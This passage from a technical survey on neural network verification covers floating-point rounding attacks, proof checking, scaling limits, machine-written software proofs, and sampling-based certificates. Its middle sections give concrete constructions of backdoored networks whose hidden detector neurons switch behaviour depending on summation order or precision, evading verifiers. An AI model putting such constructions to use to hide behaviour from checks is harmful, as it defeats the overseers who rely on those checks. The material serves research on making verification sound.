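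Vibecheck came second overall and had no penalties, even though its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", which usually means AI wrote most of the code. But on most benchmarks nobody knows the right answers in advance, so a tool that gives a false proof loses 150 points only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Otherwise, it earns 10 points.

### From real numbers to floating-point numbers

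The organizers also ran into a rounding problem that fixing bugs won't solve. Specifications are stated in real numbers, but computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after every operation. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the input has to meet the specification exactly. If the output misses by up to 10⁻⁴, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against a tool that reported a proof.

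Rounding can break properties that look obvious. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of x/(|x| + 1), a function used inside some networks. Over the real numbers it never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286.

The order of operations also affects the result. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. Computed from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is therefore 0, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 is 1. Processors that work in parallel split long sums in different ways, so the order can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together.

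Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, were the first to turn such errors into a systematic attack on verified networks. One of their attackers can choose only the inputs. The target was MIPVerify, a mixed-integer verifier, which had to prove that no small change to an image would change the network's answer. The attack has three steps:

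1. Darken an image until the verifier can only just prove the claim.
2. Use the verifier to find the permitted change that brings the network closest to a wrong answer.
3. Alter the pixels at random by up to 0.0000002 and keep whatever brings the network closer still, until rounding error tips it over.

The attack worked in 82 of 320 cases, which covered 64 images and five implementations of the same arithmetic. Its success rate varied widely. It worked on 25 of 32 colour images when the implementation was a fast graphics-card method with large rounding errors.

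The same images did not fool CROWN, the bounding method on which α,β-CROWN builds, because its bounds were too loose to prove any of the borderline claims. But Jia and Rinard also considered an attacker who supplies the network as well, and this attacker did defeat CROWN. They built a network with a neuron exactly at its threshold, so that in real arithmetic it never turns on for any permitted input, as CROWN correctly proved. In all five implementations, however, they found inputs for which rounding turned the neuron on and changed the answer. Extra layers can multiply the tiny difference by 10⁷ so that the outputs look normal.

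A small safety margin is therefore not enough when an attacker designs the network, because the attacker can make the rounding error larger than the margin. For a fixed network, a margin is enough if it exceeds a proven bound on the rounding error.

Once a safety certificate has been proved over the real numbers, rounding errors matter only in the networks that run on the real system. A barrier function used only as a proof never runs there, so its rounding errors are harmless. The controller does run, so its rounding error acts like an extra disturbance. If the vehicle's controller can be off by e, the certificate 1 − |x| covers pushes only up to 0.5 − e, though e is tiny for an ordinary network. If the barrier function also runs as a filter that blocks unsafe actions, its rounding errors matter too.

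### Networks that recognize where they are running

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) extends the attack. It distinguishes theoretical soundness, which means bounding the network's exact real-valued output, from practical soundness, which means bounding every output the deployed program can produce. Many verifiers account for rounding in their own calculations, but only so that their bounds hold for the real-valued network.

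The attack hides a detector neuron in an ordinary network. The detector adds constants whose sum depends on the precision or order of the additions, and the result switches a backdoor on or off without any special input. The test network recognized 98.11% of handwritten digits with the backdoor off and 0.11% with it on.

The detector that is hardest to catch adds 512 ones, then a large number ω, then −ω. The value of ω is the point where adding 1 stops having any effect, which is 2²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic and 2⁵³ in 64-bit. Added from left to right, the terms sum to 512 and the network behaves normally. If ω comes first, each 1 is lost to rounding, the sum is 0 and the backdoor activates. A verifier that adds from left to right gets 512 with no rounding. This is the correct real-valued sum, so more precise arithmetic would not help it find the backdoor.

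Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in a total of ten configurations. They also ran the three order-detecting networks in eight environments, covering every combination of two software libraries, a CPU or GPU, and a batch size of one or ten.

| Network | What the detector adds | Environments that open the backdoor | Verifier set-ups fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | ω, 1, −ω | any with the targeted precision | 10 of 10 |
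| Order1 | four terms of ω/4, a 1, four terms of −ω/4, all repeated 15 times | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order2 | 512 terms of 2/512, then ω, −ω | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order3 | 512 ones, then ω, −ω | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

Every verifier therefore missed at least two of the four backdoors. According to Szász and colleagues, the four set-ups that caught Order2 did so only because their bounds happened to be wide enough. Order3 is less worrying than its last column suggests, since none of the eight environments triggered it. The precision attack is more worrying, because 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic are both common. Increasing the batch from one input to ten closed the Order1 backdoor on a graphics processor running PyTorch. On a shared server, batch size can depend on how many requests arrive together, so an outsider might be able to influence it.

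The tests also included an older attack that Zombori and colleagues published in 2021, in which the supplied network triggers numerical errors inside the verifier's optimization solver. It fooled three of the eight set-ups that could process it. This attack makes the proof itself wrong, whereas with Order3 the proof is right but the program differs from the function it describes.

### Making the proof match the program

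The most direct response is to compute bounds for the arithmetic the deployed program will run. Szász and colleagues show that simple interval bounds are practically sound if the verifier uses the same order of additions, precision and rounding rules as that program. If the order is unknown or can change, there is no such guarantee, and the verifier would need to find the order that gives the most extreme result. They suspect that finding this order is computationally intractable in general, and they prove that sorting the numbers by size doesn't always produce it.

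So the operator has to keep the order fixed. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check neural network computations to within a tolerance, notes that software libraries with reproducible results exist but run slower and take more engineering effort.

Another option is to verify the program's source code, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code with known answers. On average, the tools gave the right answer in 11% of cases, a wrong one in 3%, and none in the rest. They could not reliably handle more than one network layer at a time.

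Quantized networks avoid the problem by allowing only multiples of a fixed step. If a layer's inputs are multiples of s₀ and its weights are multiples of s₁, every exact result is a multiple of s₀s₁. Jia and Rinard's condition is that s₀s₁ must be more than twice the largest possible rounding error, so that rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result. For example, if the step is 0.01 and errors are at most 0.004, a computed value of 0.4237 must represent 0.42. The verifier and the program then agree exactly, whatever the order of the additions. But the error bound has to hold for the network in question, and a detector with weights of 2⁵³ would break it, so someone must check the size of the numbers before accepting a network.

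### Checking the proof instead of the verifier

A "verified" result can be wrong if the verifier has a bug. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that fast verifiers are too complex to prove correct, so they should output proofs that a much simpler program can check. Anyone can already check a counterexample by running the network on it.

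Marabou can produce such proofs for piecewise-linear networks. The proof is a tree that follows the verifier's case splits, such as a neuron being on or off. Each branch ends with a list of linear inequalities that can't all be true and a way to combine them into a contradiction. Suppose a branch ends with x + y ≤ 1, x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 0.5. Adding the last two gives x + y ≥ 1.5, which contradicts the first. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such a combination exists whenever a system of linear inequalities has no solution. Finding it may take a long search, but the checker only has to multiply and add. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes how this led to the first checker for neural network proofs that is itself formally verified.

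The proofs can be very long because the verifier records many intermediate results it never uses. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes these, which shortens proofs by 37% to 82% on average and cuts checking time by 30% to 88%. A harder limitation is that proof-producing tools have lacked some of the methods that make verification fast. One is abstraction, which replaces the network with a simpler one that covers all its behaviour. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), Elboher, Isac and colleagues offer the first way to prove that this replacement is valid, though they call the work preliminary. The organizers of VNN-COMP want to require proofs eventually but don't yet.

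A checked proof is still a proof about real numbers. It would expose the false results on SoundnessBench and the attack by Zombori and colleagues, but it would accept Order3, because in real arithmetic the detector's sum is 512 and the backdoor stays shut. The replies therefore stop different attackers:

| Reply | Chooses inputs near the rounding limit | Supplies a network that makes the verifier err | Supplies a network that detects its environment |
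|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds for the deployed arithmetic | stopped | not stopped | stopped if order and precision are fixed |
| Quantized network | stopped | not stopped | stopped if the error bound is checked |
| Proof log and small checker | not stopped | stopped | not stopped |

When an attacker supplies the network, the operator needs both a checked proof and a program whose arithmetic matches the proof's. An untrusted barrier function that serves only as a proof is easier to accept than an untrusted controller, because the operator can check the function's proof and never run the function.

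## What a full proof costs as systems grow

All of these safeguards assume that a verifier can finish a proof. In the one-variable example of branch and bound, the hardest piece needed a width of 1/32. If a larger system needs that precision everywhere, a uniform grid has 1,024 cells in two dimensions, about 10⁹ in six and about 10¹⁸ in twelve. A computer that checked a billion cells per second would take about a second to finish the six-dimensional grid and 36 years to finish the twelve-dimensional one.

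### Why dimension costs so much

Verifiers avoid uniform grids by splitting only the boxes where they can't yet prove the inequality. The saving depends on where the inequality has little slack. If only one corner of the state space needs fine cells, and each split halves a box along all d axes, then every split produces 2ᵈ smaller boxes, only one of which needs splitting again. But if the inequality has little slack along a whole curved surface, such as the edge of a safe set, fine cells have to cover that surface. At 32 cells per axis, that takes roughly 32ᵈ⁻¹ cells.

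| Dimensions | Uniform grid | Little slack at one corner | Little slack along a surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 32 |
| 6 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 316 | 3.4 × 10⁷ |
| 12 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 20,476 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ |

In the surface case, adaptive splitting saves only a factor of about 32, whatever the dimension.

A verifier can also choose which axis to split. α,β-CROWN already has a linear lower bound for each box, so it can split the axis along which that bound varies most, as the tutorial by Li and colleagues explains. If the bound on a square is 3x₁ + 0.1x₂, it splits x₁. This usually helps when a few variables matter much more than the rest, but it isn't guaranteed to.

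High-dimensional systems tend to need smaller boxes as well as more of them. In continuous time, the rate of change of V is a sum with one product for each state variable, and linear bounds on products are loose. If x is at least a and y is at least b, a standard linear lower bound for xy falls short by (x − a)(y − b). On a box of width w, this gap can reach w², so the gaps from twelve such products can add up to 12w².

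Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies given linear constraints on its inputs and outputs. Sälzer and Lange repaired gaps in the proof in 2021 and showed that the problem is still hard with a single hidden layer. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every such problem in time polynomial in its size. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that any particular trained network is hard to verify. It also doesn't cover nonlinear dynamics, which most safety certificates must handle in addition to the network.

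### From two dimensions to six

In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained controllers and Lyapunov functions for nine systems with 2 to 12 state variables. They aimed to certify, with a full proof, as much as possible of each system's region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the system converges to its rest point.

The first training stage estimates this region with a function that Zubov's theorem describes:

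W(x) = tanh(a ∫ ‖x(t)‖ᵖ dt),

where a and p are positive constants and the integral runs over the whole future trajectory from x. The integral is larger if the trajectory strays further from the rest point or takes longer to return. W is 0 at the rest point and 1 wherever the integral is infinite, as it is for a trajectory that never converges, so the region of attraction is the set where W is below 1. For the simple system dx/dt = −x with a = p = 1, the integral is |x| and W(x) = tanh|x|, which is below 1 everywhere.

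Simulating every trajectory to the end would be slow, so the method simulates only a short stretch, sometimes just 0.01 seconds, and uses the network's estimate for the rest.

Random sampling also works badly at this stage. For a cartpole (a cart that balances a pole), the final region filled less than 1% of the training box, so nearly all random points would have fallen outside it. The method instead uses gradient descent to find points both inside and outside the current estimate. It also enlarges the box to include the farthest states that converging trajectories visit.

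The second stage is the usual loop of finding counterexamples and retraining, with an added penalty that keeps V from changing too much. Li and colleagues then checked the results at three levels:

1. A formal proof with α,β-CROWN covers every state between two levels of V.
2. A gradient search looks for states in the same set where V fails to decrease.
3. Simulations from random starting states test whether trajectories converge, without checking V.

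Formal verification also has to determine which two levels the proof can cover. Earlier methods repeated the whole check for each candidate level. This method adjusts the levels during a single run. When it finds a counterexample, it moves the nearer level just past that point. The boxes already proved remain valid because each move only narrows the claim.

The last two columns give times in seconds for dReal, the older solver, and for α,β-CROWN:

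| System | State variables | Property proved | dReal | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | convergence | 39,265 | 3.94 |
| Double integrator | 2 | convergence | 359 | 3.00 |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | convergence | 1,480 | 3.64 |
| Path tracking, wide steering range | 2 | convergence | 114 | 3.77 |
| Cartpole | 4 | convergence | no result | 76,443 |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | forward invariance only | – | 209,504 |

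("Convergence" here means reaching a very small set around the rest point and staying there.)

The newer verifier was about 30 to 10,000 times faster on the two-dimensional systems. But it took about 21 hours on the cartpole, which has four state variables. That is roughly 20,000 times as long as it took on the two-dimensional systems, an increase larger than the speedup. The extra variables explain only part of this increase, because the cartpole's equations are also more complicated.

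The proof for the planar quadrotor took 58 hours, even though Li and colleagues proved only a weaker claim, that trajectories starting with V ≤ 0.2 never leave that set. This requires V to decrease only in the thin band between 0.2 and 0.20001, because an escaping trajectory would have to cross that band upwards. The proof doesn't show that the quadrotor ever settles. For this system and two other six-dimensional ones, the full Lyapunov condition has only been tested by gradient search, which found no violations.

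### A million good trajectories and a false certificate

The largest system was a quadrotor in three-dimensional space, with 12 state variables describing its position, velocity, orientation and rotation. None of the earlier methods had produced even an estimate of its region of attraction.

Li and colleagues sampled more than a million starting states from the region that their Lyapunov function V was supposed to certify, and every simulated trajectory converged. Yet even after prolonged retraining, a longer gradient search with more restarts often still found states that violate the Lyapunov condition.

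A V with such violations is not a valid certificate for the region, but, as with the vehicle's faulty candidate, the system may still be safe.

The simulations are good evidence that failures are probably rarer than a few in a million among starting states drawn in the same way. But in 12 dimensions, a rare set of states can still be wide. A cube that fills one millionth of a 12-dimensional box has sides almost a third as long as the box's, because 0.316¹² is about 10⁻⁶. (In two dimensions, its sides would be a thousandth as long.) If every start in that cube led to a crash, a million uniform random draws would still have a 37% chance of missing it. An attacker who can choose the starting state could begin with the states where V rises. The simulated model also has no disturbances, so the million trajectories don't test what happens when an attacker can push the quadrotor in flight.

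Results on smaller systems show even more clearly that simulations are a poor test of a certificate. Li and colleagues also trained the cartpole and the planar quadrotor with the first stage alone. In every run, the sampled trajectories converged, but the gradient search still found violations. With both stages, every run passed both tests, and the cartpole also had a formal proof.

Passing a gradient search, as the three six-dimensional systems did, is better evidence, but a longer search might still find violations.

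### Faster checks and easier certificates

Restricting the form of the certificate can make it faster to check. *Hyperlyve* (Wayment, Yarbrough and colleagues, 2026) allows only ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Such a certificate, V, is linear on each of its flat-sided regions, so its lowest value in a region is at a corner, and checking the corners is enough to tell whether V is positive. The slope of V is also constant within a region, so the program checks the decrease condition by looking for the state in each region where the dynamics make V rise fastest.

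| System | State variables | Neurons | Regions | Violations found by Hyperlyve | Hyperlyve | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cubic equations | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1.2 s | 4.7 s |
| Separate cubic equations | 10 | 20 | 1,024 | 0 | 115 s | 740 s |
| Coupled oscillators | 4 | 50 | 14,474 | 3 | 390 s | over 2 hours |
| Coupled oscillators | 4 | 80 | 1,021,050 | 574 | 1,426 s | 1,458 s |
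| Coupled oscillators | 4 | 80 | 876,655 | 0 | 1,519 s | over 2 hours |

The ten-dimensional example is easier than its dimension suggests. Each variable follows dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ³ and doesn't affect the others, so V = |x₁| + … + |x₁₀| changes at the rate −(|x₁|³ + … + |x₁₀|³). You can see without a computer that this is negative everywhere except at the origin.

The times also aren't directly comparable. Hyperlyve looks for the fastest rise with an optimizer that is certain to find it only as the number of samples goes to infinity, so finding no violation of the decrease condition doesn't prove that none exists, whereas α,β-CROWN gives a proof. Wayment and colleagues call their algorithm sound and complete, but they describe the soundness of this step as "asymptotic" and suggest replacing the optimizer with formal methods. The violations the optimizer finds are still useful, since anyone can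 check them.

Even with a perfect optimizer, the number of regions could make a full proof impractical. A single layer of 80 neurons can divide four-dimensional space into at most 1.7 million regions, but it can divide 12-dimensional space into as many as about 7 × 10¹³. Checking that many at the speed of the last run in the table would take about 4,000 years.

Another approach is to train the network so that a verifier's bounds work well on it. Shi, Hsieh and Zhang's *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound* (2024) trains on certified bounds, which made one quadrotor network five times faster to verify. It splits the boxes with the worst bounds during training, so the network learns to satisfy its conditions on boxes small enough for a verifier to handle.

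Li and colleagues compared certified training with a method by Yang and colleagues that trains on counterexamples. They ran each method five times on each of six two-dimensional test cases. Certified training gave a larger region of attraction in four cases and a smaller one in two. It succeeded less often in three cases and equally often in the other three. On the planar quadrotor, its region was 19 times larger.

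The two-stage method's region for the planar quadrotor was about 150,000 times larger again, but Li and colleagues could prove only forward invariance for this system. Engineers may therefore have to choose between a smaller region with a full proof and a much larger one supported only by a search that found no failures.

### The distance to a language model

Language models are far larger than any of these systems. The companies behind the strongest models don't publish their dimensions, but those of open-weight models are public. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, represents each token (a word or part of a word) with a hidden state of 7,168 numbers at every layer. Halving each axis once would produce 2⁷¹⁶⁸ boxes, a number with 2,158 digits. The model's vocabulary of about 129,000 tokens allows around 10⁵¹¹ different prompts of 100 tokens.

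A proof is sometimes possible even in many dimensions. Verifiers can prove facts about image classifiers with thousands of input values, because each claim covers only tiny changes to one image. Most neurons stay on or stay off for every permitted change, so the network is nearly linear over those changes. A barrier function is harder to verify because it has to satisfy its conditions across a whole region, where many neurons switch.

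The number of possible inputs alone doesn't determine how hard a full proof is, either. Some recent proofs about ordinary software cover far more inputs than a language model has prompts.

### Machine-written proofs of software

Proving that a program is correct used to take years of expert work. Proving the seL4 operating system kernel correct took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The proofs apply to the compiled code, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct.

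The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by running it on many generated inputs. Each test became a specification requiring the test program to exit normally on every input, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees cover inputs under 64 MB and assume a particular model of a RISC-V processor and Linux. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 180 million lines of proof in total, including about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed.

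The proofs can cover every file at once with general arguments, such as showing that a loop always stops before the end of a buffer. They don't check files one by one, because there are about 10^154,000,000 possible files of up to 64 MB.

Other projects have produced proofs of similar size. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used AI agents to prove security properties of the code library behind the Signal messaging app, in about 6.5 million lines of proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a 13-million-line, computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, had forecast that AI would change the economics of verification, because a model can keep trying until the proof checker accepts its proof.

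Proofs about learned networks probably won't become easier to produce in the same way. Software usually works for a reason that a proof can spell out, such as a length check before the program copies data. Mathematicians had known a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem since the 1990s. Gradient descent produces a network's weights without an explanation of why they work. If the only argument for a network's safety is that each of 10¹⁸ boxes has a positive bound, a language model can't write that proof any faster than a verifier can check the boxes.

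Shorter proofs may exist for some networks, since the hardness theorem doesn't rule them out, and language models may turn out to be good at finding them. In the clearest success so far, the LLM2Cert example, a few lines of algebra proved a condition that the solvers couldn't settle, but the language model had written both the certificate and the controller as short formulas rather than networks. This approach could make many control problems easier to certify. It helps much less if the system is itself a language model, because the dynamics then contain the whole network.

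A proof also needs a precise statement of what to prove. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications and models. The Signal proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that the proof checker cannot verify. A control engineer can usually write down the unsafe states, and OSS-Fuzz already had its tests, but nobody has a comparable definition of a harmful answer from a language model.

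The progress carries over more directly to the software around a network, because verifiers, proof checkers and the programs that run networks are ordinary code. Cordeiro and colleagues argued in 2025 that fast verifiers were too complex to prove correct, but that is now less certain. Proofs about compiled code might also show that a deployed program computes the function that the verifier analysed, including its rounding. Both kinds of proof would make a certificate more trustworthy, but they would not reduce the number of boxes the verifier has to check.

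## Guarantees from samples, and why an attacker is not a sample

When a full proof is impractical, engineers settle for a weaker statement. They may prove that failure has a small probability, draw random samples and infer that failures are rare, or search for a counterexample and report that they found none. These results rest on different assumptions, though they can look alike in a summary, and an attacker gets around each in a different way.

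### A proved bound on a probability

Suppose the only disturbance to the vehicle is a rare gust of wind. At each step, with probability 0.001, a gust pushes it 0.6 to one side, and otherwise d = 0. Two gusts in quick succession can push the vehicle out of its lane, but they are very unlikely, and a supermartingale certificate proves an upper bound on the probability that the vehicle leaves its lane.

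Such a certificate is a function M that is high where the system is in danger, the opposite of B. Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti (2022), in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*, use four conditions:

1. M(x) ≥ 0 at every state;
2. M(x) ≥ 1 at every unsafe state;
3. M(x) ≤ γ at every permitted starting state;
4. from every safe state x, the expected value of M after the next step is at most M(x) + β.

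The probability of becoming unsafe within H steps is then at most γ + βH. To prove this, we freeze the system when it first becomes unsafe. The expected value of M starts at no more than γ and gains at most β per step, so after H steps it is at most γ + βH. If a fraction P of all possible runs have become unsafe by then, those runs contribute at least P to the expected value, because M is at least 1 in each of them. The other runs can't lower the total, because M is never negative. So P ≤ γ + βH. If β = 0, M never rises on average, so it is a supermartingale, and the bound γ holds for all time.

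For the vehicle, let M be 0 where |x| ≤ 0.8, 0.001 where |x| is between 0.8 and 1, and 1 outside the lane. If |x| ≤ 0.8, only a gust can take the vehicle past 0.8, and no gust can take it past 1, so the expected value of M after one step is at most 0.001 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁶. If |x| is between 0.8 and 1, a gust may take the vehicle out of the lane, but without one it returns to within 0.5, so the expected value of M is at most 0.001, which is no higher than its current value. This gives γ = 0 and β = 10⁻⁶, so the chance of leaving the lane within 1,000 steps is at most 0.1%.

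Mathiesen and colleagues use a neural network for M and check the conditions over whole boxes of states, with linear bounds like those of α,β-CROWN. On a model of vehicle dynamics, they proved a safety probability of 87%, while an older polynomial method gave 0% or ran out of computing resources. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, 2025) extends neural certificates of this kind to continuous time. These are full proofs, but only for systems whose disturbances really are random.

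An attacker who controls the gusts pushes by 0.6 twice, and a vehicle that starts at 0.8 is certain to leave the lane. Neustroev and colleagues criticize worst-case reasoning as too conservative for many practical purposes, because it can include trajectories that have zero probability. That objection is fair if the disturbance is wind, but an attacker can choose one of those trajectories.

To cover an attacker, condition 4 needs a maximum. If a is the attacker's choice and the rest of the disturbance is random, the condition becomes

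max over a of E[M(next state)] ≤ M(x) + β.

The proof still holds without changes because it uses only the limit on each step, not how a was chosen. Suppose the attacker can add a push of up to 0.1 at every step while the gusts stay random. A single gust can now take the vehicle out of the lane from anywhere beyond 0.6, so M has to be 0.001 from there to the edge. β stays at 10⁻⁶, but γ rises to 0.001 because the vehicle may start at 0.8. The bound for 1,000 steps therefore doubles to 0.2%.

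This form assumes that the attacker moves before the random part is known. If the attacker sees the gust first, the maximum belongs inside the expectation, which can make a large difference. Someone who calls a coin before the toss is right half the time, and someone who calls it afterwards is always right. (The vehicle's bound happens to hold either way.)

The model's randomness may also differ from the world's. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that tests condition 4 while the system runs, by placing imaginary bets that M will rise more than the condition allows. If the certificate is valid, these bets don't make money on average, so the monitor's wealth is itself a supermartingale. By the argument above, if the monitor starts with 1 and raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20, the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 5%, however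 long the system runs. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) applies monitoring to neural barriers that may never have been valid, because their training penalizes violations without ruling them out. But a monitor needs time to gather evidence, and an attacker who needs only two pushes may succeed before the alarm goes off.

### What n clean samples show

Without a proof over all states, one can draw states at random and count failures. Suppose a candidate certificate fails on a random draw with probability ε. The chance that n independent draws all pass is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). This bound equals 5% when εn = ln 20, or about 3. So after n draws without a failure, one can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. For 99.99% confidence, the 3 becomes 9.2.

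The candidate has to be fixed before anyone draws the samples. A network that has trained on a set of states will tend to pass on those states, so the test needs fresh ones. The scenario approach relaxes this rule for convex problems, in which an optimizer adjusts a few numbers until every sampled constraint holds. Each adjustable number lets the optimizer fit the solution to one more sample, and the bound has to allow for that. If R is the number of samples that actually determine the solution (at most the number of adjustable numbers), the chance that the true failure rate exceeds ε is at most

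Σ C(n, k) εᵏ(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to R − 1.

With R = 1, this is again (1 − ε)ⁿ. With 1,000 samples and 95% confidence, the bound on the failure rate is about 0.3% for one adjustable number, 1.6% for ten and 12% for a hundred.

Bounds of this type are called "probably approximately correct" (PAC), where "probably" refers to the confidence and "approximately" to the fraction ε that may still fail. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) uses a PAC bound for controllers under random noise. Ordinary training produces a certificate, and a linear program then adjusts some of its weights to satisfy the sampled constraints. This scales better than the same paper's method based on proved bounds, but the PAC bound still allows the certificate to fail in some states.

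*Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (2025) applies a similar idea to classifiers. The method draws enough random inputs that, with high confidence, at least one lands in every region of a certain kind whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold. It then checks whether the classifier's answer is stable around each input. The number of inputs needed doesn't depend on their dimension.

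After the box counts of full verification, that is a very attractive property. But sampling escapes the dimension only because it measures a bad region by its probability. For a ball of radius 0.05, a tenth as wide as the unit cube that contains it, that probability falls steeply as the dimension grows:

| Dimensions | Share of the cube | Draws for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.008 | 380 |
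| 6 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.7 × 10⁷ |
| 12 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 9 × 10¹⁵ |

If a 12-dimensional certificate fails only inside a ball of radius 0.05 in the unit cube, a million random samples (as many as the simulated flights of the 12-dimensional quadrotor) have about a 3 in 10 billion chance of finding the ball. An attacker who uses the gradient may still find it quickly. Suppose the ball is at the centre of the cube and the certificate's margin at each state is the distance to the centre minus 0.05. A random state is typically about 1 away from the centre, and the gradient there points directly away from the centre, so an attacker who moves against it reaches the ball in about 20 steps of length 0.05.

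The statistical statement is still true, since random states almost never fail, but it doesn't apply to an attacker who chooses the state. It does give some protection against a weaker attacker who can only draw k states from the same distribution and use the worst. That attacker's chance of success is at most kε. With ε at 3 in a million, the bound is 0.3% for a thousand tries, but for a million tries it is above 1 and useless. Sampling bounds for language models also depend on where the inputs come from, as does the conformal calibration that sets alarm thresholds for agents from past scores.

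One can sample only what is random and take the worst case over what the attacker controls. In *Adversarially Robust Stability Certificates can be Sample-Efficient* (2021), an adversary perturbs the dynamics that generate each training trajectory. Under suitable stability assumptions, learning a certificate this way takes no more data than learning one without an adversary. If every sample is a random start together with the worst permitted attack from that start, the 3/n bound covers an optimizing adversary who can't choose the start. This requires finding the true worst attack for every sample. If a gradient search is used instead, a sample without failures shows only that the search didn't find any.

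### Estimating a maximum that nobody has seen

Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026), in *SCORE*, combine gradient search with statistics. They want to show that a Lyapunov function V decreases throughout a region around the rest point, apart from a small core that needs a separate proof. This means that the largest rate of change of V in the region must be below zero. The method estimates that largest value in four steps:

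1. Start many searches at random states. Each search climbs the gradient towards higher rates of change, with some random noise added to every step.
2. Divide the final values into blocks and keep only the largest from each block.
3. Fit these block maxima with a curve from extreme value theory, which describes the largest of many random draws much as the bell curve describes their average. The fitted curve ends at a finite value, which serves as the estimate of the true maximum.
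4. Repeat the fit on resampled data to get an upper confidence bound on that value. Accept the certificate if the bound is below zero and the data fit the curve well enough.

The search would quickly find the ball in the last example, since the gradient points to it. Zanotta and colleagues applied the method to a Lyapunov function for the two-dimensional Van der Pol oscillator. An exact technique had proved 95% of the true region of attraction with this function, and their method certified 83%, so its estimate was conservative.

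They also accepted a certificate for a 500-dimensional system at a nominal confidence of 99.99%. With the same ten-minute limit, the exact methods reached only 2 to 20 dimensions. However, the 500-dimensional system was linear, so its stability can be determined exactly by checking whether all the eigenvalues of its matrix have negative real parts. A laptop can compute 500 eigenvalues in about a second. The experiment shows that the method can run at that size, but not that it is reliable for nonlinear systems of that size.

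The extrapolation may also be unreliable in so many dimensions. According to the theorem behind the method, a smooth peak in N dimensions gives the curve a shape parameter of −2/N. The curve then ends N/2 scale units above its location parameter, which is a typical value for the block maxima. For N = 500, the shape parameter is −0.004 and the distance is 250 units. If the fit gives −0.008 instead, the estimated distance is only 125 units, so a small error in the fit can put the estimated maximum far below the real one.

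Zanotta and colleagues call their result a "conditional statistical certificate". The theorem assumes that the searches have mixed, meaning they have run long enough for their positions to follow a known long-run distribution wherever they started. A finite run can't confirm this without a separate mathematical bound on the mixing time. The goodness-of-fit test can't confirm it either, because samples can match the curve well and still come from only part of the region.

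An attacker who supplies V can exploit this gap. On the 12-dimensional unit cube, let the rate of change of V be −0.5 − 0.1r², where r is the distance from the centre. Then add a narrow peak, an off-centre ball of radius 0.05 in which the rate climbs to +0.1. The certificate is now false. The peak still meets the theorem's geometric assumption, which excludes plateaus but allows a single rounded maximum however narrow it is. The result depends on the temperature T, which controls the noise in the search:

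- At T = 0.1 the searches move around freely, but their long-run distribution puts less than 10⁻¹² of its weight inside the ball. Even with perfect mixing, a million samples would almost certainly miss it.
- At T = 0.005 nearly all of the long-run weight is inside the ball. But outside it the gradient points to the centre of the cube, so a search can get in only by accident, which would take tens of billions of steps or more.

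Either way, the samples reflect only the broad hill, whose top is at −0.5, so the method would probably accept the certificate. An outside attacker using the same kind of search would also miss the peak, but the attacker who planted it already knows where it is.

### Sampling whole training runs

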